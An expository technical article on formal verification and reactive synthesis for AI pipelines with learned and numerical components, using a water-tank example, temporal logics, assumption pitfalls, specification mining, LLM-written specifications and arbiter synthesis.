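# Automated reasoning and reactive synthesis for AI pipelines with numerical and learned components

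## Pipelines, system-level properties and the tools that prove them

An AI pipeline is a chain of components in which each one's output is the next one's input. In a typical pipeline, a neural network interprets a sensor's signal, a numerical solver then computes a prediction or a plan, decision logic picks an action, and an actuator carries it out. Automated reasoning is the field of computer science that builds programs to prove or refute mathematical statements, including statements about other programs. Reactive synthesis, a neighbouring field, uses programs to construct a system from a description of how it must behave over time. Both fields developed around digital circuits and conventional software. Pipelines are harder to handle because nobody can write down what a neural network should return for every possible image, and because solvers compute with rounded numbers and usually stop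 a little short of the exact answer.

A water tank with a camera and a pump illustrates the difficulty. Once a minute, the camera photographs the tank and a neural network reads the water level from the picture. A solver predicts the level a minute later if the pump runs and nobody draws water. The decision logic runs the pump if that prediction is at most 90 cm and otherwise leaves it off. A running pump adds 5 cm a minute, and users can draw any amount from 0 to 2 cm a minute. The level must stay between 10 and 90 cm.

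Each part passes its own test. The network's reading is within 3 cm of the true water level on all test pictures, and the solver's prediction is within 1 cm of the exact value. Given exact predictions, the decision logic never lets the water rise above 90 cm. When the parts are connected and the water is at 89 cm, the network returns 86 cm. From that reading the solver should predict 91 cm, but it returns 90 cm, so the pump runs. Nobody draws water, and a minute later the level is 94 cm. Although every component met its specification, the water rose 4 cm above the limit, which is the sum of the network's 3 cm error and the solver's 1 cm error. The engineers had set both errors to zero when they tested the decision logic.

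### Faults of the combination

Errors in more realistic pipelines are less tidy than this. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, studied a simulated Cessna that taxis along a runway. A camera on the right wing feeds a neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command. The aircraft fails if it strays 10 m or more from the centreline. They approximated the set of starting states that end in failure, once with the real network and once with an ideal one whose estimates are always right.

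The real network caused additional failures. From some starting positions to the right of the centreline, its estimates followed a painted side marking, so the controller steered the aircraft towards the marking and off the runway. The aircraft taxied correctly when the researchers covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch. It also taxied correctly at night, when the marking was too dark to see, but further along the runway darkness hid the centreline and caused new failures. Random simulation took 145 runs on average to produce the marking failure once.

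In their second case, a network picks a waypoint for an indoor robot and a numerical component, a spline planner, computes a smooth path to it. In one run the waypoint lay inside a wall, so following the path would cause a collision no matter how well the planner computed it.

A similar interaction occurred on a public road in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the street. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the driving system reported no sensor or system failure, and its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and "other". It discarded her tracking history at every switch, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or move along the next lane. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before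 impact, but a rule that Uber had added against false alarms then suppressed braking for one second. Discarding the history or delaying the braking might have been tolerable alone, but together they used up nearly all the time between detection and impact.

The crash isn't a clean example, however, because one part had a plain defect. The design made no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The NTSB also gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. A later case isolates the link between perception and action better. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) describes software that recognised flooded roads and slowed the car, but still drove into the water.

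The usual scores for perception miss faults like these. In *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024) observe that developers often optimise perception for accuracy, precision and recall, separately from the decisions that depend on it, and that the usual training objectives ignore the severity of an error's consequences. In the tank, a reading 3 cm too low is harmless at 50 cm but breaks the limit at 89 cm. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) presents a training method that accounts for each error's effect on the whole system. In a vision-based collision-avoidance system for aircraft, the method cut collision risk by up to 37% against a baseline.

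### Properties of the whole loop

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write the pipeline and its surroundings as one equation:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t,\, g(h(x_t, e)))$$

Here $x_t$ is the physical state at step $t$, $e$ stands for conditions such as fog or lighting, $h$ is perception, $g$ is the controller and $f$ is the physics. In the tank, $h$ is the camera with its network, $g$ is the solver with the decision logic, and $f$ adds the pump's water and subtracts what users draw. Because the loop is closed, an error in $h$ changes the next state, which changes the next picture. A proof about $g$ that assumes a perfect $h$ therefore establishes little about the whole system. Miao and colleagues collected 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which the car became unsafe with real vision networks in the loop. A correction at run time kept the car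 safe in 33 of them.

A system-level property is a requirement on the behaviour of the whole loop. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) gives the example of an automatic emergency brake that must always keep the distance to an obstacle above 5 metres. This requirement does not define an obstacle in pixels, which would be difficult because a colour camera of 1000 by 600 pixels can produce $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$ different images.

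The system-level property also narrows down where the network needs attention. Dreossi and colleagues analyse the braking system twice, once with a classifier that is always right and once with one that is always wrong. A misclassification can matter only where the results differ. Their method searches for violations and does not prove that none exist. In the tank example, whatever the network returns, water at 85 cm or below cannot rise above 90 cm within one minute, and water at 12 cm or above cannot fall below 10 cm. Over that minute, the network's output can therefore affect whether the water stays within these limits only if the level starts above 85 cm or below 12 cm.

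The tank's controller is a reactive system, meaning that it keeps reading inputs and producing outputs and never finishes. Unlike a sorting program, it has no final answer to check, so a statement of its correctness has to be about infinite runs. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for such statements. It adds four main operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if–then". In the examples, $h$ is now the water level, *on* means the pump is running, and *ready* means the camera has delivered its first picture.

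| Operator | Holds at step $i$ if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always, $G\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at step $i$ and at every later step | $G(10 \le h \le 90)$: the level never leaves its band |
| eventually, $F\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at step $i$ or at some later step | $F(h \ge 50)$: the level reaches 50 cm at some point |
| next, $X\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at step $i+1$ | $X\,\mathit{on}$: the pump runs in the next minute |
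| until, $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ | $\psi$ holds at some step $j \ge i$, and $\varphi$ holds at every step from $i$ up to $j-1$ | $\neg\mathit{on}\;U\;\mathit{ready}$: the pump stays off until the first picture arrives, and the picture does arrive |

Operators combine. $G\,F(h \ge 50)$ means that the level is at 50 cm or more again and again, forever.

A safety property states that something bad never happens, and a finite part of a run is enough to refute it. For example, once the water reaches 94 cm, $G(h \le 90)$ is violated regardless of what happens later. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, and no finite part of a run can refute it because the good thing may still happen. Strictly speaking, $F(h \ge 50)$ is therefore untestable, since a tank that has stood at 20 cm for a year has not yet violated it. "The level reaches 50 cm within 20 minutes" is a safety property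 because it is refuted if 20 minutes pass without the level reaching 50 cm. Engineers who want a property they can check often prefer a deadline for this reason. However, a system can often satisfy a safety property by doing nothing, as a pump that never runs keeps the water below 90 cm forever.

### What the tools take in and give back

An SMT solver (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories) takes a logical formula over numbers or other data and searches for values that make it true. To check the tank's decision logic for one minute, let $x$ be the true level, $a$ the network's error, $b$ the solver's error and $w$ the water drawn. The question is whether the pump can run and the level still end above 90:

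$$x + a + 5 + b \le 90,\quad |a| \le 3,\quad |b| \le 1,\quad 0 \le w \le 2,\quad x + 5 - w > 90$$

The answer is "satisfiable", with an example such as $x = 89$, $a = -3$, $b = -1$, $w = 0$, which is the failure from the beginning of the section. Lowering the threshold in the first inequality from 90 to 86 forces $x \le 81 - a - b \le 85$, so the level ends at 90 or below, and the answer becomes "unsatisfiable". This is a proof covering infinitely many combinations of real numbers, which testing could not provide. For harder arithmetic, such as sines or exponentials, an SMT solver may also return "unknown" or run out of time.

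A model checker takes a model of a finished design and its environment, together with a temporal property, and either proves that every run satisfies the property or returns a run that violates it. Suppose the model rounds all quantities to whole centimetres and the water starts at 10 cm. With the threshold at 90, the shortest run that exceeds the upper limit takes 17 minutes. With the threshold at 86, a model checker can prove $G(10 \le h \le 90)$, because the level climbs until it is between 76 and 90 cm and then stays in that range.

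Proof assistants, such as Lean and Isabelle, require much more human work. A person writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof, often with automation for routine steps, and a small trusted program checks every inference. The proof assistant either accepts the proof or reports the step that does not follow. The extra work makes it possible to prove general theorems. For example, a single proof could show that, for every value of $\delta$, a threshold of $90 - \delta$ respects the upper limit whenever the combined error is at most $\delta$.

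All of these proofs are about a model of the system. In the tank example, the 3 cm error bound came from a set of test pictures. If a fogged lens produces an error of 10 cm, the proof still holds for the model but no longer applies to the real tank.

### Verification and synthesis

Verification begins with a finished design $S$. If $u$ is an infinite sequence of inputs that the environment may produce, the question is whether

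$$\forall u:\ \mathrm{run}(S,u) \models \varphi$$

that is, whether the run of $S$ on every such $u$ satisfies the property $\varphi$. Synthesis begins without $S$ and looks for one:

$$\exists S\ \forall u:\ \mathrm{run}(S,u) \models \varphi$$

$S$ must choose each output based only on the inputs it has received so far. Suppose the pump must run in exactly those minutes in which somebody draws water, and $S$ must decide at the start of each minute. Some runs satisfy this requirement, but no system can guarantee it, because no system knows in advance whether somebody will draw water. A synthesis tool would report that the requirement is unrealizable, which means that the fault lies in the requirement or in the assumptions about the environment. A failed verification, by contrast, yields a bad run of one particular design, and another design might satisfy the requirement.

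Synthesis spares engineers the cycle of design, check and repair, but it makes the specification more important. A synthesis tool works only from the formula, without the unwritten common sense that an engineer applies when designing by hand. If the formula leaves out the lower limit of 10 cm, a pump that never runs satisfies it.

In 1962, the logician Alonzo Church presented the reactive synthesis problem to the International Congress of Mathematicians. He asked how to construct a circuit that meets a logical requirement on how its outputs relate to its inputs. J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber found an algorithm for this in 1969. In 1977, Amir Pnueli proposed temporal logic for reasoning about programs, which gave engineers a far more readable way to write requirements on systems that never stop. Pnueli and Roni Rosner studied synthesis from linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1989. The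 worst-case complexity of this problem is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

None of this work had learned components in view. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, a paper whose first version dates from 2016, set out what stands in the way of AI systems that are provably correct against mathematical requirements. They listed five challenges:

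- Modelling the environment. Nobody can list all the variables of rush-hour traffic, and a model that permits every conceivable behaviour produces so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless.
- Writing the specification. It is unclear what a formal specification of "recognises humans" would even look like.
- Modelling systems that learn. A network has thousands of parameters or more, and it may go on changing after somebody has verified it.
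- Building the computational engines. Training and testing need realistic data in quantity, and many requirements are matters of degree where most existing tools return yes or no.
- Designing systems that are correct by construction. Digital circuits have theories of how to combine verified parts, and systems with learned parts had none.

On specification, they advised stating the requirement for the whole system and leaving the learned component without an exact one. The tank example and the 5-metre rule for the emergency brake both follow this advice. The network still makes errors, and somebody has to justify the number that accounts for them, such as the 3 cm.

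Engineers therefore start by specifying the property and the conditions under which they claim it. Here, the level must stay between 10 and 90 cm when the draw is at most 2 cm a minute. Next they synthesise decision logic that keeps the property with a margin for error, which is 4 cm in the tank. They then have to prove that this margin is large enough, by showing that the network's error is at most 3 cm for every picture in some stated set and by bounding the arithmetic error, which includes the solver's 1 cm and the rounding inside the network. If the best provable bound for the network is 6 cm, the threshold has to drop to 83 cm and the synthesis has to start again. Proofs will probably not cover some conditions, such as a fogged lens, so engineers enforce the property in those conditions at run time with a component that can override the pump. They then combine the results into one claim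 about the tank, which is valid only if each result's assumptions hold wherever they rely on it. The last step is to judge how much of that claim is true of the tank as built, and whether similar claims for general-purpose AI models have comparable support.

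## Writing the property and the environment assumptions

Reactive synthesis treats the decision logic and its environment as two players that take turns setting the values of variables. An engineer therefore begins a specification by dividing the variables between the players.

For this purpose the tank gets a stronger pump and heavier demand, which makes the arithmetic simpler, and its band becomes 1 to 9 decimetres for the level $x$. In each step, the network first returns a reading $y$, which differs from $x$ by at most $e$, and the decision logic then sets the pump command $u$ to 0 or 2. An iterative solver, which no longer predicts the level, now sets the pump's speed, and its error makes the flow $v$ from a running pump differ from 2 by at most $\eta$. Finally, users draw an amount $d$, anywhere from 0 to 1, and the next level is

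$$x' = x + v - d$$

The system controls only $u$. The network and the solver are part of the pipeline, but the decision logic cannot control their errors, so those errors belong to the environment, as does the demand. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) divides a camera-based loop in the same way and analyzes whether the system stays safe under the worst perception error and the worst disturbance. A guarantee against the worst combination also covers all milder ones, but it requires a wider margin.

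The order of moves also matters, because the pump is set before the demand is known. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) distinguishes Moore machines, which produce each output before receiving the current input, from Mealy machines, which receive the input first. Suppose the band were only 4 to 6.5, with exact readings and an exact flow. At a level of 4.8, running the pump gives 6.8 if users draw nothing, and leaving it off gives 3.8 if they draw 1. Users can bring the level to such a point from anywhere in the band, so no controller that sets the pump first can guarantee that the level stays in the band. A controller that received the demand first could guarantee this by running the pump only when $x-d$ is below 4.

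### Numbers inside temporal formulas

Classical LTL combines statements that are either true or false. For the tank, an engineer can let *high* stand for $x > 7$ and write $G(\mathit{high} \to u = 0)$, but this leaves out the fact that pumping raises the level. *Issy* (Heim and Dimitrova, 2025) presents a specification language and synthesis tool that allow comparisons between numbers directly in the formula. A prime marks a variable's value in the next step, the keyword "assume" introduces a condition on the environment, and "assert" introduces a requirement on the system. If all the assumptions hold, all the assertions must hold. In one of the paper's examples, a system balances the load on two components. The assumption $F\,G(\mathit{add} \le 0)$ means that from some point on nobody adds load, and the system must then bring both loads to zero and keep them there.

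The tank's specification has the same form, $\mathrm{Ass} \to \mathrm{Gua}$, with

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Ass} \;=\;& (1 \le x \le 9) \;\wedge\; G(0 \le d \le 1) \;\wedge\; G(|y - x| \le e)\\
&\wedge\; G(u = 0 \to v = 0) \;\wedge\; G(u = 2 \to |v - 2| \le \eta)\\
&\wedge\; G(x' = x + v - d)\\[4pt]
\mathrm{Gua} \;=\;& G(u = 0 \vee u = 2) \;\wedge\; G(1 \le x \le 9)
\end{aligned}$$

The first condition has no temporal operator, so it constrains only the starting level. The last assumption describes the physics of the tank. It is needed even though it looks obvious, because Issy lets the system choose the next value of every variable declared as its own. If an engineer declares the level $x$ as a system variable and forgets the equation, the "controller" can set $x$ to 5 in every step, and the tool will report success. A similar mistake is to let the decision logic read $x$. In the real tank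 it can read only $y$, so nobody could build the resulting controller.

Seshia and colleagues add that a running system should be able to check its own assumptions, and that engineers may have to accept a stronger assumption than necessary to make this possible. A flow meter can check $0 \le d \le 1$. Nothing on the tank can check $|y - x| \le e$ directly, since a device that measured $x$ would make the camera unnecessary. Comparing successive readings gives a partial check. With the pump off and $e = 0.5$, the reading can rise by at most 1 from one step to the next, so a larger rise proves that some assumption is false. This check would probably miss the error caused by a lens that fogs up slowly.

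### Scoring a run by its margin

An LTL formula is either true or false of a run, so a tank that hovers at 8.99 does as well as one that stays near 5. Signal temporal logic (STL) gives each temporal operator a time window and gives each run a score, usually called its robustness. Smith and Leahy (2026), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, set out the standard definition, which builds the score of a formula from the scores of its parts:

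| Formula | Score at time $t$ |
|---|---|
| $x \ge c$ | $x - c$ |
| $x \le c$ | $c - x$ |
| $\neg\varphi$ | the score of $\varphi$ with its sign reversed |
| $\varphi \wedge \psi$ | the smaller of the two scores |
| $\varphi \vee \psi$ | the larger of the two scores |
| $G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | the smallest score of $\varphi$ between $t+a$ and $t+b$ |
| $F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | the largest score of $\varphi$ between $t+a$ and $t+b$ |

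A run of the tank with levels 5, 7, 6.4, 5.4 and 7.4 scores 1.6 on the formula $G_{[0,4]}(x \ge 1 \wedge x \le 9)$. At each step, the score of the inner part is the distance to the nearer limit, which gives 4, 2, 2.6, 3.6 and 1.6, and "always" takes the smallest. The same run scores $-0.6$ on $F_{[0,4]}(x \ge 8)$, because its highest level, 7.4, is 0.6 below 8.

A positive score implies that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative score implies that it does not. A run with a score of zero may or may not satisfy the formula. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) illustrates this with the condition $x - 3 > 0$, whose score is $x - 3$. At $x = 3$ the score is 0 and the condition is false, whereas $x - 3 \ge 0$ would have the same score and be true.

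The size of the score can show that the tank's level stayed in the band despite errors in the network's readings. If the five levels above are those readings and $e$ is 0.5, each true level lies within 0.5 of its reading, so the true run scores at least 1.1 and must have stayed in the band. This works because the size of the score is never greater than the distance a run can shift before the formula's truth value changes. It can be smaller, according to *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016). For example, "$x \ge 5$ or $x \le 5$" is true of every level, yet it scores 0 at $x = 5$.

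However, a good score describes only one run, and different demand could have produced a bad one. The score of a conjunction also compares quantities that may be unrelated. If the formula included the water's temperature, the score would compare a margin of 1.6 decimetres with a margin of 2 degrees, and the engineer would have to decide how many degrees are equivalent to a decimetre.

### Requirements on perception

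The tank's specification contains $|y - x| \le e$ but no definition of a water surface in pixels. Omitting the definition is convenient for a water level but unavoidable for a pedestrian, because nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, point to evidence that people cannot fully capture such categories in rules and also need examples. A training set supplies examples, whereas a specification covers infinitely many cases at once. They argue that a training set cannot replace a specification because the examples are always incomplete, may not be representative, and often include few of the rare situations in which safety is at stake.

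They also estimated what share of the methods recommended by ISO 26262, the safety standard for road-vehicle electronics, remain usable without a specification. Weighted by strength of recommendation, only about half of the verification methods do, even when people can interpret the software. The share for testing methods is almost the same.

One solution is to state the requirement on the whole system, like the 5-metre rule for the emergency brake. Another is to state it on a quantity between perception and decision, as in the tank. Miao and colleagues use a general version of the second solution called a perception contract, a map $M$ that assigns to each true state $x$ a set of permitted estimates. For every safe state and every listed condition of light and weather, the network's estimate must lie in $M(x)$, and the controller must keep the system safe for every estimate in $M(x)$. In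 the tank, $M(x)$ is the interval from $x - e$ to $x + e$.

The second condition is ordinary mathematics and can be checked by proof. Miao and colleagues describe work on such contracts in which researchers checked the first condition only against data, because the network and its dependence on weather were too complex for a proof. This gap may have affected Miao and colleagues' own cruise-control experiments. They suspect that in the 12 scenarios they could not correct, the set of possible states they had learned from data did not contain the true state.

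Other researchers use another program to define the missing concept. *CAMUS* (2019) observes that few arrays of pixel values make sense as images, and that no formula picks those out. It therefore includes a driving simulator in the specification, so that a pedestrian is whatever the simulator draws when its settings include one. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes training a second network $g$ to recognise, say, stop signs. A verifier can then handle a requirement on the driving network $f$ such as "whenever $g$ recognises a stop sign, $f$ brakes". Both specifications are precise, but they describe the simulator's pedestrians or $g$'s stop signs rather than real ones. If $g$ misses a stop sign half hidden by a branch, $f$ may drive past it without violating the requirement. By contrast, $x$ in the tank's formula is a real level that anyone can measure with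 a ruler, so people can at least discover that the assumption is wrong.

### How assumptions go wrong

Engineers add assumptions mostly because a tool has reported that the specification is unrealizable, and it is easy to add too much. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example that they simplified from a real hardware design. A system must eventually answer each request with a grant, and it must not give a grant in the step after a cancel signal or another grant:

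$$G(\mathit{req} \to X\,F\,\mathit{grant}) \;\wedge\; G((\mathit{cancel} \vee \mathit{grant}) \to X\,\neg\mathit{grant})$$

No system can do this, since the environment may send *cancel* forever. The assumption $G\,\neg\mathit{cancel}$ repairs the specification, but the resulting system can ignore the cancel signal. A better assumption is $G(\mathit{req} \to X\,F(\neg\mathit{cancel} \vee \mathit{grant}))$, which only requires that each request is followed by a later step with no cancel signal or with a grant. Chatterjee and colleagues show that a unique weakest sufficient assumption does not always exist, so no tool can always find one.

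The corresponding mistake for the tank would be to assume $G(d = 1)$ because the measurements came from a busy afternoon. Under that assumption, if the flow is exact and the level starts at 5, a controller that ignores the camera and runs the pump every other step meets the specification, because the level alternates between 5 and 6. If nobody draws water one night, the same controller takes the level to 7, 7, 9, 9 and 11.

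An implication is also true whenever its left side is false, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. If the assumptions contradict each other, every controller meets the specification. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore require that some environment can satisfy the assumption whatever the system does. This condition also excludes a subtler case, in which the assumptions are consistent but the system can make them false. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare it to a coach who promises a win provided that no player gets injured, and then injures a player. Their formula is

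$$(G\,F\,r \;\wedge\; G(r \to X(\neg r\,W\,g))) \;\to\; G(r \to X\,g)$$

Here $r$ is a request, $g$ is a grant, and $W$ is "weak until", which does not require the grant ever to come. The formula assumes that the environment sends requests infinitely often but never sends another before receiving a grant. If the system never grants anything, the environment cannot meet both assumptions, so the system satisfies the formula.

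Many tools use a restricted form of LTL called GR(1) (generalised reactivity of rank 1) because synthesis is much faster for it. Each side of the implication consists of starting conditions, conditions that always hold, and conditions that hold again and again. GR(1) synthesis usually uses a stricter version of the implication, in which the system must keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment has kept its safety assumptions. This rules out the trick above, since the system would break its guarantee before the environment broke any assumption. But Bloem and colleagues show that the trick still works if the grant only has to come eventually.

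The same thing can happen with the tank. Suppose its outlet sits at a height of 3, so an engineer adds the assumption $G(x < 3 \to d = 0)$. The engineer also assumes $G\,F(d = 1)$, believing that users will always come back, and requires $G\,F(x \ge 5)$ so that the level keeps returning to at least 5. Starting from 5, the system leaves the pump off. After at most three full draws the level is below 3 and nobody can draw any more, so $G\,F(d = 1)$ is false. This makes the implication true, and the level has never left its band, but the tank stays nearly empty forever.

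*Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) includes an established check for this in a tool that synthesises robot supervisors, which pick a robot's next action when the last one has succeeded or failed. The check drops the system's other requirements and replaces its liveness guarantee with "false". Since "false" can't be satisfied, a system that still wins must have forced the environment to break an assumption. In the tank example, the check would flag the idle pump. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) combines a similar analysis with a search for superfluous assumptions, which would help here. With exact readings, running the pump below 5 refills the tank whether or not users return, so the engineer can delete $G\,F(d = 1)$, and the system can no longer win by forcing the environment to break it.

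Conner and colleagues found that the danger also arises outside textbook formulas. In six comparisons, which included a coffee maker, a simulated warehouse-style task and a quadcopter, they tried several ways of writing the liveness requirements for robots that retry failed actions. One formulation, which relied on a fairness assumption about retries, produced controllers that were formally correct but could enter cycles from which the robot could never reach its goal. Their tool now checks each synthesised controller for such cycles and does not generate robot software from a controller that contains them.

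Even a reasonable assumption doesn't settle what the system should do after it fails. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st plane appears, the implication is satisfied whatever the system does next, so the system may stop serving all the planes. Likewise, after a single draw of 1.2, the tank's controller has no obligations for the rest of the run. They list four goals for a system, of which standard synthesis guarantees only the first: to be correct when the assumptions hold, to do its best when they fail, to keep trying when success is possible but not certain, and to help the environment satisfy the assumptions.

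### Specifications from recorded runs and from English

Writing all this by hand is slow. One kind of tool that could help is a specification miner, which looks for a formula that separates good recorded runs from bad ones. Ordinary miners don't distinguish the variables the system controls from those the environment controls. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) presents GR1Mine, a miner that takes this division as input and fixes the formula's outer shape in advance. It tries small formulas before large ones until it finds one that fits, meaning that good runs that satisfy the assumptions also satisfy the guarantees, and bad runs satisfy the assumptions but violate a guarantee.

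Given 20 good and 20 bad runs for each benchmark, GR1Mine found a formula for all 60 benchmarks whose original specification was in GR(1) form, and for 38 of 60 others. Synthesis succeeded for all 98 formulas. A general LTL miner found 51 formulas, of which 12 were unrealizable. One of the 12 required the system to eventually set a request line high, which only the environment can do.

A mined formula can be realizable and still not be the intended one. Kouteili and colleagues generated the runs from specifications they already had, but an engineer with a real tank has only its logs, which somebody has to label. If no bad run in the logs fell below 1, nothing in them would lead the miner to include the lower limit.

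Language models can be used to translate an English description directly. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) tests this on 57 circuit specifications from the annual synthesis competition, at the largest sizes used there. Each specification has a handwritten English description, with the original formula kept as the reference. One describes a detector that may raise its output only after all 27 clients have reported since it last did so. The best conventional tools can solve only 19 of the 57, even when given the formula.

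Gemini 3.1 Pro then worked from the English by two routes. In one it translated the description into temporal logic and designed a circuit from its own translation. In the other it designed the circuit directly. A model checker compared each circuit with the reference formula and with the machine's translation. The averages over three runs, out of 57, were:

| Route | Circuits that met the reference formula | Circuits that met the machine's translation |
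|---|---|---|
| English to formula to circuit | 30.0 | 33.7 |
| English to circuit | 31.7 | 30.7 |

When it started from the reference formulas instead, the same method solved 38.3 circuits, seven or eight more than when it started from English. The intermediate formula did not improve the designs.

The translations look weaker. Of the 57, a checker proved an average of 9.3 equivalent to the reference and 8.7 different from it. It timed out on 26.3, and the other 12.7 still had syntax errors after three attempts. About half of the decided cases therefore differed from the reference, though they were not necessarily wrong, since an English description can allow more than one reading. *Natural Synthesis* concludes that shifts in meaning are not a dominant problem, because 25.7 circuits met both the machine's translation and the reference. But another 8 met the translation and were not shown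 to meet the reference, and a user without a reference formula would have taken all 33.7 as proven.

An incomplete or mistaken specification can let faulty code pass a formal proof. In a programming task from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a program had to pair numbers with no common divisor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that only ruled out pairs of even numbers, so a program that paired 3 with 6 could still pass. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) warns that a model that sees the code along with the requirement may copy the code's mistake into the specification, and the faulty code then passes.

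People are not good at checking a formula by reading it. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods, whether STL formulas would keep a player in a simple capture-the-flag game safe and let it finish its task. They were right 45% of the time on average and tended to approve wrong formulas. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) found recurring misconceptions about LTL among researchers as well as learners. It is probably safer to test a formula on runs whose verdict is already known. For example, a tank run that falls to 0.8 should get a negative score, and if it doesn't, the lower limit is missing.

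## Synthesising decision logic over finite states

If every variable in a specification has finitely many values, a program can decide whether the specification is realizable and, if it is, build the decision logic. It turns the formula into an automaton, the automaton into a two-player game, and a winning strategy for the game into a circuit or a program. An arbiter, which shares one resource between two requesters, is small enough to show every step. Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroSynt*, specify it as

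$$G(r_0 \to F\,g_0) \;\wedge\; G(r_1 \to F\,g_1) \;\wedge\; G\,\neg(g_0 \wedge g_1)$$

In each step the environment sets the requests $r_0$ and $r_1$, and the system then sets the grants $g_0$ and $g_1$. Every request must eventually get a grant, and the system must never give both grants at once.

### From a formula to a circuit

An automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a run one step at a time. The arbiter's automaton must track which requests are still open: none, only requester 0's, only requester 1's, or both. A run is correct if it contains no double grant and if each requester has no open request at infinitely many steps.

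To check both requesters, the automaton also stores a number $k$, which starts at 0. If $k = 0$ and requester 0 has no open request at the end of a step, $k$ becomes 1. If $k = 1$ and requester 1 has no open request at the end of a step, $k$ returns to 0 and the automaton labels that step with a 2. It labels all other steps with a 1. A double grant leads to a dead-end state, where all further labels are 1. The four possible combinations of open requests and the two values of $k$ give eight states, and the dead end brings the total to nine.

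A parity automaton labels each step of a run with a number and accepts the run if the largest label that occurs infinitely often is even. With suitable labels, parity automata can express any LTL formula. For $F\,G\,p$, for example, a step gets a 0 if $p$ is true and a 1 if it is false, so the automaton accepts exactly the runs in which $p$ is false only finitely often.

The automaton becomes a game when two players, the environment and the system, choose its input. At each step, the environment picks the requests, the system picks the grants, and the automaton moves to its next state. The system wins if the automaton accepts the resulting infinite run.

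A solver works backwards from the label 2. If $k = 1$, the system can force a 2 in one step by granting requester 1, whatever the environment requests. If $k = 0$, it can grant requester 0 to make $k$ equal to 1, and then force a 2. The system can therefore always force another 2 from any state except the dead end. The other eight states are its winning region, and its winning strategy is to grant requester $k$.

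If no requests are open at the start, this strategy visits only four states. The grants depend only on $k$, so a tool can merge the four states into two. The circuit then needs one bit of memory for $k$, which flips in every step. The grant $g_0$ is on when $k = 0$, and $g_1$ is on when $k = 1$. This arbiter ignores the requests, which is allowed because the formula does not forbid unrequested grants.

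Most specifications of practical interest need far larger automata. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) builds the automaton and solves the game at the same time, because a small part of the automaton is often enough to determine the winner. Each state carries formulas that describe what the rest of the run must satisfy, and a machine-learning model uses them to predict which part to build next. A bad prediction slows the tool but can't produce a wrong answer, since the solver still has to find a winning strategy. The tool also keeps several winning moves open in each state for as long as it can, to make states easier to merge.

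### A demand that no system can meet

Now suppose that the output $o$ must always equal the next input $i$:

$$G(o \leftrightarrow X\,i)$$

The automaton stores the last output and goes to a dead end if the next input differs from it. The environment wins by always sending the opposite of the last output, which takes the automaton to the dead end in the second step, whatever the system does.

In these games exactly one player has a winning strategy, so "unrealizable" means that no design can meet the specification, not just that the tool failed to find one. Many tools can return the environment's winning strategy as proof. Here that strategy is a circuit with one bit of memory, and an engineer who doubts the result can check it by playing against the circuit.

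If the players swap variables, the formula becomes $G(i \leftrightarrow X\,o)$, and the system only has to repeat the previous input. Křetínský and colleagues use a similar formula, where a grant must follow each request one step later, as their example of a realizable specification. But they list the request under the system and the grant under the environment, so the example as printed is unrealizable.

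### What synthesis costs

The game needs a deterministic automaton, in which the run so far determines the state. In a nondeterministic automaton, the choice of next state can depend on what happens later, but the system has to choose its outputs without knowing the future. A formula of length $n$ can require a nondeterministic automaton with about $2^n$ states, and making that automaton deterministic can add a second exponential. Ignoring constants, $n = 5$ gives $2^{32}$ states, or about 4 billion, and $n = 10$ gives a number with 309 digits.

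LTL synthesis is complete for doubly exponential time, which means that an algorithm can solve it within that time and that every other problem solvable within that time can be translated into it. Every algorithm therefore takes doubly exponential time on some formulas. Many formulas are much easier than the worst case. The arbiter's formula has 17 symbols, not counting brackets, and nine states were enough for it.

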